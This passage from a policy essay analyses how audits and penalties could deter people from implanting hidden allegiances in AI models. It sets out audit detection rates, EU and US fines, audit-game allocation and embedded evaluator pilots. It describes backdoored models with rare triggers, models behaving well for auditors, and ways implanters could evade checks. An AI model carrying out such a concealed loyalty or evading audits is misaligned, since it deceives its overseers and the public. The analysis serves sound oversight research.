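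The other advantages look weaker. A list of names raised Lamerton and Roger's detection rates from zero to a few per cent of answers. Impersonating the principal would not have exposed their models, which react to the user's opinions, not the politician's presence. Comparing models from different companies can reveal an allegiance only if it is active during the comparison, and these companies' models already disagree about politics for innocent reasons.

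Implanters can also practise against known audit methods, and the essay concedes that a competent one would already have done so for the obvious tests. Defenders have the clearest advantage over a lone employee or a supplier, because the company wants to catch them. If the company's leaders are the implanters, defenders lose most of their advantages, because the leaders control the training process, the logs and the supposedly clean earlier version of the model.

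Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of models can contain implanted backdoors that no efficient test will find. The shared blind spot κ may therefore stay above zero however good audits become.

### Plausible ranges for *d*

None of these studies measured *d* for a realistic allegiance in a leading commercial model, so the ranges below are inferences from their results. They assume a thorough audit using several methods, an implanter who has trained the model not to confess, and a finding specific enough to justify an investigation.

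| What the auditor has | Plausible *d* | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, no suspects | 0–20% | Lamerton and Roger found nothing; audits of the hardest models by Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded 22% of the time, with ten guesses |
| Conversation and a list of likely principals | 5–30% | Names helped Lamerton and Roger a little, but the trigger condition remained unknown |
| Weights and a clean earlier version | 20–60% | Shenoy and colleagues reached 59% with many false alarms; Talaei and colleagues reached 30–100% on small models |
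| Weights, a clean version and complete training data | 40–80% | All three teams with such data succeeded in the exercise that Marks and colleagues describe, but the data stated the key facts |

The chance of detection is near the bottom of each range if the allegiance has a rare trigger, and near the top if it often affects ordinary answers. The last two rows assume that the records and the earlier version are genuine. If the company's leaders have falsified them, the odds in one of the first two rows apply in practice, even if the auditor officially has full access.

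These are overall chances for a first audit, so they already allow for allegiances that no method can find. The formula for repeated audits counts this blind spot separately, so an auditor has to divide these chances by 1 − κ before using them there. If a first audit succeeds 40% of the time and κ is 0.2, then *d* in that formula is 50%.

False-alarm rates are even less certain, because most of these studies tested few clean models or none. A more useful benchmark would mix many unmodified models with the disloyal ones, hide the proportion from the auditors, and allow them one accusation per model.

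## Are the penalties large enough, and would they be imposed?

An audit that finds 40% of hidden allegiances makes implanting one unprofitable on average only if the penalty is at least one and a half times the gain and is always imposed when the audit finds one. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to set penalties for AI developers, but not with hidden allegiances in mind.

### The fines

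Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company breaks the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, supplies misleading information, or refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The maximum is 7% or €35 million for AI practices that the Act bans, according to the text of Article 99 in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. These practices include deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, a description that would fit some hidden allegiances.

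American fines are much smaller. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. Its penalty clause, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators originally set these fines at $10 million and $30 million, and enforcement starts only in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

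Illinois adopted the same penalty amounts as New York in July 2026, and most of its law also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, starting in 2028. But those auditors will check whether a company follows its own published safety framework, so they could give a clean report without testing a model for a hidden allegiance.

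The table shows the deterrence threshold *T* for three illustrative gains, assuming that punishment also takes the gain away. The EU rows are for a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion.

| Maximum fine | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $100 million | Gain of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| $3 million (later violations in New York or Illinois) | 76.9% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
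| $300 million (EU, 3% of turnover) | 3.2% | 25.0% | 76.9% |
| $700 million (EU, 7% of turnover) | 1.4% | 12.5% | 58.8% |

A $1 million fine would deter a company that stands to gain $100 million only if the company faced a 99% chance of punishment. New York's original $10 million fine would have lowered the required chance only to 91%. A prosecutor might count each misleading document as a separate violation, but lowering the required chance to 50% would take a hundred documents.

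If the company can keep its gain, the state fines in the table deter nothing. The $300 million fine requires a 33% chance of punishment to deter a gain of $100 million, and it cannot deter a gain of $1 billion.

The state fines are small partly because the laws have another purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim.

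### What a prosecutor could charge

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk is narrow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that quietly steers contracts to its principal's friends would not meet this definition. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which could matter if the principal is a president.

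Developers must also report certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. If the company's leaders implanted a hidden allegiance, the model may be deceiving everyone except those leaders.

The easiest violation to prove might be a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including by insiders. This requirement would apply well to a rogue employee's changes, but a chief executive could argue that a change he had ordered was authorised.

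California and the EU also treat ignorance differently. SB 53 exempts a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time, which would often protect a company deceived by an employee or a supplier. The EU can fine a company for negligence without proving that its leaders knew about a hidden allegiance, so companies have a reason to look for allegiances that other people have implanted.

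Ordinary criminal law allows harsher penalties. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, and lying to a federal agency usually carries up to five. Someone who sold the government a model as impartial while knowing that it served somebody else might be guilty of both. But wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so it fits a dishonest sale better than quiet influence over public opinion. A false-statement charge requires a statement, so a regulator could make a named executive sign a declaration that the company knows of no undisclosed loyalties in its model. If the declaration were false, prosecutors could charge the executive who signed it.

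### Who bears the loss

The fines above fall on companies, while the gain may go to one person. An executive who owns 10% of a company that has to pay $300 million bears $30 million of the loss. If the allegiance is worth $100 million to the executive, the threshold is 77%, compared with 25% if the company both received the gain and bore the loss.

An employee acting alone pays none of the fine. A firm that only sells training data is not a frontier developer under SB 53 or a model provider under Article 101, so neither law's fines apply to it. These implanters have more to fear from prison, lawsuits and the end of a career. If someone offered an employee $5 million to plant a backdoor, and the employee considered prison and disgrace as bad as losing $45 million, the threshold for deterrence would be only 10%. It would be much higher for a foreign agent who expected to leave the country before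 being caught.

A company's largest loss might be its customers. If a developer worth $300 billion lost a tenth of its value after a scandal, its owners would lose $30 billion, and the threshold for a gain of $1 billion would fall to about 3%. But the risk of losing customers deters a developer only if they would find out and could switch to a competitor. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the state's annual summaries will be anonymous, so a customer might never learn which company had the problem.

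Losing permission to operate could hurt as much. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state, but the fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees, so a company would have little reason to fear losing that permission. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If a six-month block cost a company $5 billion, the threshold for a gain of $1 billion would be 17%.

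The same draft would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. Neither draft is law, but a developer in California or New York has some reason to doubt that the state fines will last.

### What happens after detection

In 1961, when the arms-control debate was mostly about how to detect violations, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after inspectors caught a country breaking an agreement. He had argued in a 1960 RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection deters only a violator who fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question*, quotes his warning that even highly reliable inspections will not stop a country that expects to "discourage, circumvent,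 or absorb our reaction".

An AI developer could discourage a regulator from punishing it by threatening to withdraw a model that hospitals and ministries depend on. It could also avoid punishment by blaming an employee, and it could easily pay a fine of $1 million.

The sanction probability, σ, is the chance that a developer is punished once an audit has found an allegiance. If audits take place with probability *p* and succeed with probability *d*, implanting stops being profitable when *pd*σ ≥ *T*. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator acts on 80% of findings, proves its case in 70% of those, and 80% of the resulting penalties survive appeal. Then σ is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. For the company facing a $300 million fine over a gain of $100 million, the necessary chance of detection rises from 25% to 56%. If *T* is above 45%, even certain detection would not deter implanting.

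A penalty could be reduced or cancelled at several points in the EU's procedure. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The fine must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. These are sensible protections against false alarms, but they lower σ if the evidence is ambiguous. In the American states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, so σ depends heavily on one office's priorities and budget.

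Iklé also distinguished measures that restore the earlier situation from measures that punish. He thought restoration alone deterred poorly, because the violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". A regulator that only orders a company to withdraw a disloyal model and retrain it has the same problem. The company loses the allegiance and some money for retraining, but if *L* is close to zero, *T* is close to 100%.

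Regulators may also be less likely to impose heavier penalties. In that case, a heavier penalty can deter developers better than a lighter one when the gain is small, but fail when the gain is large. Suppose a regulator would impose a $300 million fine in 80% of cases where an audit finds a hidden allegiance, but a block costing the company $5 billion in just 10% of them. To deter a developer who would gain $100 million, audits must find 31% of allegiances if the regulator relies on the fine and 20% if it relies on the block. If the developer would gain $1 billion, audits must find 96% with the fine, and the block fails to deter even if they find every allegiance.

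A company that has paid one fine may also try again. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a firm that can redesign its violation after each penalty so that the regulator has to detect it again. When penalties are limited, the firm may comply, stop once it is caught, or keep redesigning. Extra monitoring can make it stop, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, the regulator finds more violations and does more work while the harm continues. A developer could similarly replace a discovered allegiance with one that is better hidden. If each version brought in $10 million before discovery and cost $2 million to build, fines of $1 million or $3 million would not deter it.

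### Lessons from smuggled bombs

Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) studied penalties and inspections together in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*. They asked whether the United States must inspect every shipping container to deter terrorists from smuggling in a bomb. In their game, the defender chooses how many containers to inspect and whether to threaten retaliation, and the smuggler then decides whether to attempt it.

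Let *G* be the value of a successful attack to the smuggler, *e* the cost of the attempt, *R*ₛ the cost of retaliation after a success, and *R*ᶠ its cost after a failure. With one bomb, the attempt stops paying when the share of containers that the defender inspects reaches:

*p* = (1/*d*) × (1 − (*e* + *R*ᶠ)/(*G* − *R*ₛ + *R*ᶠ))

If the attempt costs nothing and success escapes retaliation, this is the familiar *T*/*d*, with *R*ᶠ as the penalty. The table shows some illustrative results when an attempt costs 5% of *G*, retaliation costs 90% of *G*, and inspecting the right container finds the bomb 90% of the time:

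| When retaliation follows | Share of containers to inspect |
|---|---|
| Never | impossible |
| After a failed attempt only | 55.6% |
| After a failed or a successful attempt | 5.6% |

Using publicly available data, Haphuriwat and colleagues found that inspecting only some containers is unlikely to deter an attacker unless the defender can credibly threaten very severe retaliation, in which case it may be enough. They concluded that the retaliation policy may matter at least as much as the percentage of containers inspected.

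Their model assumes that the defender carries out its threats. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, added a third stage, in which the defender decides whether to retaliate. The defender may not follow through when retaliation is expensive, when the public would give it little credit for retaliating, or when backing down would do little damage to its reputation. A smuggler who sees this takes the threat less seriously, so the defender has to inspect more containers.

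A government that relies on one developer's model would disrupt its own work by blocking it. Shan and Zhuang mention that a defender can commit itself in advance with a trip wire. For AI, a law could make suspension automatic once a second investigation confirms an allegiance, and ministries could keep a contract with another supplier so that they can continue working during a suspension.

### When success puts the principal beyond punishment

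An allegiance that helps its principal take over the government resembles the middle row of the smuggling table, because punishment is possible only if the takeover fails. A milder version of this problem is that a US president can pardon federal crimes, including those of an executive who built the allegiance for him. He cannot cancel a state's civil penalties, which is one reason to keep several jurisdictions involved and a drawback of federal bills that would override state law.

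When a hidden allegiance could put its principal beyond a court's reach, an audit has to find it before that happens. Suppose one audit regime finds 60% of allegiances before a model's release and none afterwards, while another finds only 20% before release but 95% within three years. If the penalty equals the gain, deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection, so both regimes deter someone whom a court can punish at any time. But if the allegiance would put its principal out of reach soon after release, only the first regime deters. The number of allegiances a regulator eventually finds could therefore be a poor measure of deterrence.

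The implanter might also fail without an audit. Let *q* be the chance that someone finds the allegiance and the implanter is punished before it acts, and let *s* be the chance that it succeeds otherwise. If every failed attempt leads to punishment, implanting stops paying when:

*q* ≥ 1 − (1 − *T*)/*s*

Suppose the prize is worth nine times the penalty, so that *T* is 90%. If the attempt is certain to succeed once the model is in use, the chance of early detection must also reach 90%. If it would succeed half the time, 80% is enough, and if it would succeed one time in five, 50% is enough. If it would succeed only one time in ten, the implanter is deterred without any audits. Blocking measures, such as monitoring what models do and keeping people in charge of essential decisions, therefore reduce the number of audits needed. But someone who wants to rule a country may well value the prize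 at 99 times the penalty, and then the chance of early detection must still reach 90% even if only one attempt in ten would succeed.

### Staying outside the scheme

A developer may also be able to avoid audits by declining to join a voluntary scheme or by leaving a country that requires them. Heavy penalties can make this more attractive, because an honest developer might be wrongly penalized.

Let *B* be the benefit of membership in the scheme, such as access to government contracts, and *K* the cost of complying. A member who cheats is fined *F* with probability *x*, and an honest member is wrongly fined with probability *h*. If cheats keep their gain *G*, honesty is at least as good as cheating when *F* ≥ *G*/(*x* − *h*). If staying out is worth nothing, joining is at least as good as staying out when *F* ≤ (*B* − *K*)/*h*.

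Suppose belonging is worth $200 million, complying costs $50 million, and an allegiance would bring in $100 million. The range of fines that would work depends on how often the regulator punishes the innocent:

| Cheats fined | Honest members fined | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine that honest developers accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | $263 million | $7.5 billion |
| 40% | 15% | $400 million | $1 billion |
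| 40% | 25% | $667 million | $600 million |

In the last row, no fine works, because any fine that deters cheating also drives honest developers away. Better detection, fewer wrongful fines, and a larger benefit of membership each widen the range of workable fines. The benefit of membership would probably grow as more countries and customers took part.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that a developer gains nothing by staying out of the scheme. A developer outside the scheme can implant an allegiance without facing an audit. If the allegiance would still be worth $160 million to an outsider, the developer will stay out however small the fine is, because honest membership is worth at most $150 million. A voluntary scheme could therefore attract honest developers and miss the ones it most needs to examine. Governments and large companies could counter this by buying only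 from members, so that an outsider's model has few users to influence.

Compulsory schemes are harder to avoid. New York's law applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer can escape it only by leaving that market. But a company that stays can still refuse an examination. In the EU, refusing access to a model carries the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover, as breaking most of the other rules for general-purpose models. A developer that expected an audit to expose a hidden allegiance would rather pay the fine for refusing, because refusal would keep its customers from seeing the proof and its executives from facing a fraud trial. To remove that incentive, a law would have to make refusal as bad for the developer as the worst finding, for instance by suspending the model until auditors get access.

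## Which developers, suppliers and stages should get the checks?

Even a regulator that can compel developers to cooperate has a limited number of auditors. It has to divide their time among companies, among each company's models and suppliers, and among the stages of a model's life, from the training data to updates after release.

### Spreading effort or concentrating it

An inspector should split its time between two parties when extra effort brings diminishing returns, and spend it all on one, chosen at random, when it brings increasing returns. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) reached this result in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* and calculated how much time it takes to deter both parties.

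Take two developers who will each stay honest if the chance of detection is at least 40%. Suppose first that auditing has diminishing returns, with each day finding 5% of the allegiances that the earlier days would have missed. A ten-day audit of each developer would then find 40%, so 20 days' work deters both. If the auditor instead chose one developer at random, each would go unaudited half the time, so the audit would have to find 80% of allegiances, which would take about 31 days.

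Now suppose that returns increase, so that the chance of detection grows with the square of the time spent and reaches 100% after 40 days. A 40% chance of detection then takes just over 25 days per developer, or about 51 days for both. An 80% chance takes about 36 days, so auditing one developer at random takes less time.

Concentrating effort on fewer audits has a limit. If an auditor picks one of two developers at random, each faces at most a 50% chance of detection. If deterrence required 60%, one audit would not be enough, however thorough. Deterring twenty developers who each need a 40% chance takes at least eight audits, even if every audit is perfect.

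The returns to time spent on an AI audit probably increase at first and diminish later. Auditors need time to get access and learn how a company works before they can find much. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that giving an auditor a million documents achieves no more than giving them nothing, because auditors mainly need access to people. Once auditors have settled in, they presumably try the most promising methods first, so they find less in later weeks.

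Suppose that the first ten days of an audit find nothing and that each later day finds 5% of the allegiances that remain. Detection per day is then highest for an audit of about 27 days, which finds 58% of allegiances. With 135 days for ten developers, the auditor could audit five of them, chosen at random, for 27 days each, and an allegiance at any of the ten would have a 29% chance of being found. Dividing the time equally among all ten would reduce that chance to 16%. The auditor should divide its time equally only if it has at least 27 days for each developer.

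Avenhaus and Kilgour also found that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can waste a lot of it. A law that gave every developer the same short audit each year could have this effect.

### Weighting checks by what is at stake

Some models are worth much more to an implanter than others. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) modelled this problem in *Audit Games*, using the example of hospital staff who may look up patients' records without permission. In their model, the auditor can check only one of several targets. It announces the probability of checking each one and the size of the punishment, and the violator then picks the most profitable target. Blocki and colleagues prefer a public announcement partly because of the computer security principle that a system should be safe even if attackers know how it works.

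For example, suppose a developer has three models, and an allegiance would be worth $100 million in the one that ministries use, $40 million in a coding model and $10 million in a small chatbot. The penalty is $50 million, and the auditor can examine one model and is certain to find any allegiance in it. The table compares equal checks with the plan that does most to reduce the implanter's best option:

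| Model | Equal checks | Implanter's expected gain | Weighted checks | Implanter's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries' model | 33% | $50 million | 61% | $8 million |
| Coding model | 33% | $10 million | 35% | $8 million |
| Chatbot | 33% | −$10 million | 3% | $8 million |

Weighting the checks cuts the implanter's best expected gain from $50 million to $8 million at no extra cost. Raising the penalty to $80 million would eliminate the gain, with checks of 56%, 33% and 11%. But Blocki and colleagues assume that harsh punishment also harms the auditor. In a hospital, for example, it makes staff fearful and less productive. A government that punished a developer it relied on would also harm itself.

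The weights should reflect what an implanter could gain, which may have little to do with a company's size. A small firm whose data goes into every leading model could be a more valuable target than a large developer with few important customers. The regulator could also misjudge a target's value. If someone valued the chatbot at $40 million because soldiers use it, the weighted plan would still leave them an expected gain of $37 million. A minimum audit rate for every model would limit the harm from such mistakes.

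Much of what a regulator knows about a model's uses will come from its developer, who might understate the model's importance to attract fewer audits. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a similar problem with welfare claims, in which an agency commits to a different audit rate for each possible claim. The more a false claim would pay, the more often the agency has to check claims of that kind. An AI regulator would likewise have to audit supposedly unimportant models often enough that developers wouldn't gain by lying about them. Das and colleagues also find that adjusting the rates after seeing everyone's claims brings no advantage. But they assume so many claimants that no single one affects the overall pattern of claims, which isn't true of a dozen leading developers.

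### Taking a quick look first

A regulator can also test every model briefly and use the results to decide where to send its auditors. Suppose it has 300 days for 100 models. A thorough audit takes 20 days and finds 60% of allegiances. A first look takes one day and flags 10% of clean models. The table shows the chance of detection for allegiances that the first look flags 60% of the time, as often as clean models, or never, assuming that the two stages are independent:

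| Plan | Flagged 60% of the time | Flagged 10% of the time | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 thorough audits at random | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| First look at all, then audits of the ten or so flagged | 36% | 6% | 0% |
| First look at all, then audits of five flagged and five others | 19% | 6% | 3% |

The initial test quadruples the chance of catching a crude allegiance. It does some harm when the allegiance is well hidden, because it takes time that could have gone into five more audits. If the implanter knows the test and is certain to pass, the second plan doesn't deter at all. The regulator should therefore keep changing the test and reserve some thorough audits for models that pass it.

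In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts (2%) for the company's model Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

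An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three. It missed the fourth because it left out some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts only while gathering material for outside reviewers. A first look can therefore miss cases if the list of what it covers is incomplete. It also needs a simple sign to look for, and a hidden allegiance may leave none as obvious as a web address.

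### Developers with a record

A developer's past conduct is another easy way to decide how often to check it. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a scheme in which an inspector keeps two lists of companies. The inspector rarely checks companies on the first list, but moves any it catches breaking the rules to the second, where checks are more frequent and penalties heavier. A company must then earn its return to the first list through good conduct.

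Putting developers who are caught on the second list can help when the law allows only small fines. A $10 million fine deters a developer that would gain $100 million only if the chance of punishment is at least 91%. If being caught also means five years on the second list, at a cost of $20 million a year in extra audits and delays, the required chance falls to 48%. The scheme would also make it harder for a company to replace each allegiance that auditors discover with a better-hidden one.

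But in Harrington's model, a company may do best by cheating while on the first list and complying while on the second. That is tolerable for pollution, where every clean year helps, but a disloyal model could do most of its damage before anyone catches its developer. Proven allegiances are also so rare that nearly every developer would be on the first list. A regulator could instead move developers to the second list for missing records, unexplained changes to a model's weights or false statements to auditors.

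### Which stage to examine

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, lists three problems with this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

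Apollo is mainly concerned with models that develop harmful goals by accident, but all three problems apply to hidden allegiances. In the worst case that Davidson and colleagues describe, a disloyal model passes its allegiance to its successors inside the company before any customer uses it. Weak procedures could let someone swap the weights after an audit. In August 2026, according to Krywko, the research laboratory Transluce reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and that they tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. A model with a hidden allegiance could likewise behave well when the user appears to be an auditor.

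According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), auditors could examine training by testing intermediate versions of the model, inspecting the data and exercises it learned from, and reading a log explaining the developer's decisions, such as adding a set of examples halfway through. They can do this during training, so it need not delay a release.

Apollo suggests starting with two successive versions that behave differently and examining only the training data used between them, so that the developer has to share less confidential data. For a hidden allegiance, this could shrink the search from millions of documents to a few thousand. This approach would not help if the allegiance had a rare trigger, because the two versions would then appear to behave alike. Intermediate versions could also provide the clean earlier model that many detection methods need,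 but auditors would have to collect them during training, before anyone has a reason to falsify them.

After training, a developer may use many versions of a model besides the one it sells to the public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) mention research models, previews for partners, versions made for particular customers and weights held in a customer's own data centre. They use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. An implanter who wants to influence a single ministry might put the hidden allegiance in the version made for that ministry.

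Updates can also make an audit out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an approach that would repeat tests after significant changes, such as connecting a released model to new tools. Changes to a model's written instructions can matter too. xAI blamed an unauthorised change of this kind for Grok's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, and an audit before release could not have found it. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

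Suppliers should get their own checks because one supplier can affect many developers. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. The error was accidental, but a supplier could cause deliberate harm just as widely.

Selling the same tampered data to many customers is also risky for the supplier. If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing the tampering, the chance that at least one does is 67%. This deters the supplier only if a developer that notices tells the regulator. A supplier that tampers with only one customer's order has a 20% chance of being noticed. If developers had to keep a copy of everything they bought, auditors could compare what the supplier sold to different customers.

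| Stage | Whom a check is most likely to catch | How an implanter might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' data and tools | A supplier that tampers with a widely sold product | Tamper with one customer's order |
| Training data, records and intermediate versions | An employee who adds examples or swaps weights | Falsify the records, if the company's leaders are responsible |
| Finished model | Anyone who hides an allegiance crudely | Use a rare trigger |
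| Internal use | Someone whose model is already acting for its principal | Keep the model off monitored systems |
| Updates after release | An employee who alters a running model | Make the change between checks and then undo it |

An implanter can choose which stage to target as well as which model, so this is another audit game. If auditors study every finished model closely but never visit suppliers, an implanter will prefer to work through a supplier. The regulator should keep moving effort to the stage where an implanter's expected gain is highest, until the expected gain is the same at every stage.

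### Many shallow audits or a few deep ones

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | Does it catch deliberate concealment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | No |
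| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal workings, samples of training data and logs, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Not if it is sophisticated or long-running |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Mostly |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and surprise visits | Several million dollars a year | Yes, except by entirely new methods |

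Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither level is likely to catch company leaders who are determined to hide something, because AAL-1 auditors largely rely on what the company tells them and AAL-2 auditors assume it isn't actively deceiving them. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

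The best level depends partly on whether the company is helping. Suppose a regulator has $6 million a year for twelve developers and chooses at random when it can't audit them all. An audit costs $500,000 at AAL-1, $1 million at AAL-2 and $3 million at AAL-3. The detection rates are again illustrative:

| Level | Developers audited | Detection rate if leaders are hiding the allegiance | Chance of being caught | Detection rate if the company cooperates | Chance of being caught |
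|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 12 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| AAL-2 | 6 | 15% | 7.5% | 50% | 25% |
| AAL-3 | 2 | 60% | 10% | 70% | 12% |

AAL-2 audits work best when an employee or supplier has implanted the allegiance and the company wants to find it. When the company's leaders are responsible, the deepest audits (AAL-3) work best, even though only two developers receive one. But leaders then face a 10% chance of being caught, which deters them only if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. Giving all twelve developers an AAL-3 audit would raise that chance to 60% and would cost $36 million a year.

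A shortage of experts might be a bigger obstacle than money. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and Krywko reports that there are too few qualified people. A regulator could instead give every developer a basic audit and send its best team to one or two chosen at random.

The auditing framework might also need to cover more kinds of risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check for at least four: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social problems such as addiction to AI. Tampering by an employee is a security failure, but an allegiance that a company's leaders ordered doesn't fit neatly into any of the four.

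### What auditors can see at the end of 2026

In December 2025, most outside evaluators could use models only as ordinary customers do, according to Brundage and colleagues. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

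OpenAI's first arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) to study whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

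Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to review some of OpenAI's internal tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, but they can't publish results about unreleased models. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

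Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships.

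These pilots may well improve safety, but they are poorly suited to deterring hidden allegiances. OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the subjects with them in advance, so the checks are not random. The assessors are also looking for models that work against their developer, whereas a model loyal to the developer's chief executive may be doing what its developer intended. OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for accidental flaws, but a guilty developer could use the time to remove an allegiance and destroy the evidence.

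### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Three reviews about Anthropic that METR published in autumn 2026 show how much depends on access. Two of them assess parts of the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic issued in August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

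For the other two, published in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust, though METR was at least able to disclose that the redactions affected important evidence.

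The reviews therefore show that outsiders can challenge a company's account of its own risks, especially when they see more than the published version, but the reviews cannot establish that Anthropic's models have no hidden allegiances. In the section that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, the argument that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low takes up less than a page. Reviewers who see only the company's report can judge whether such an argument makes sense, but not whether the facts behind it are true.

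### Which laws require outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to these reviews voluntarily. The yearly audits due in Illinois from 2028 will check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. California requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but the code is voluntary. It also makes exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

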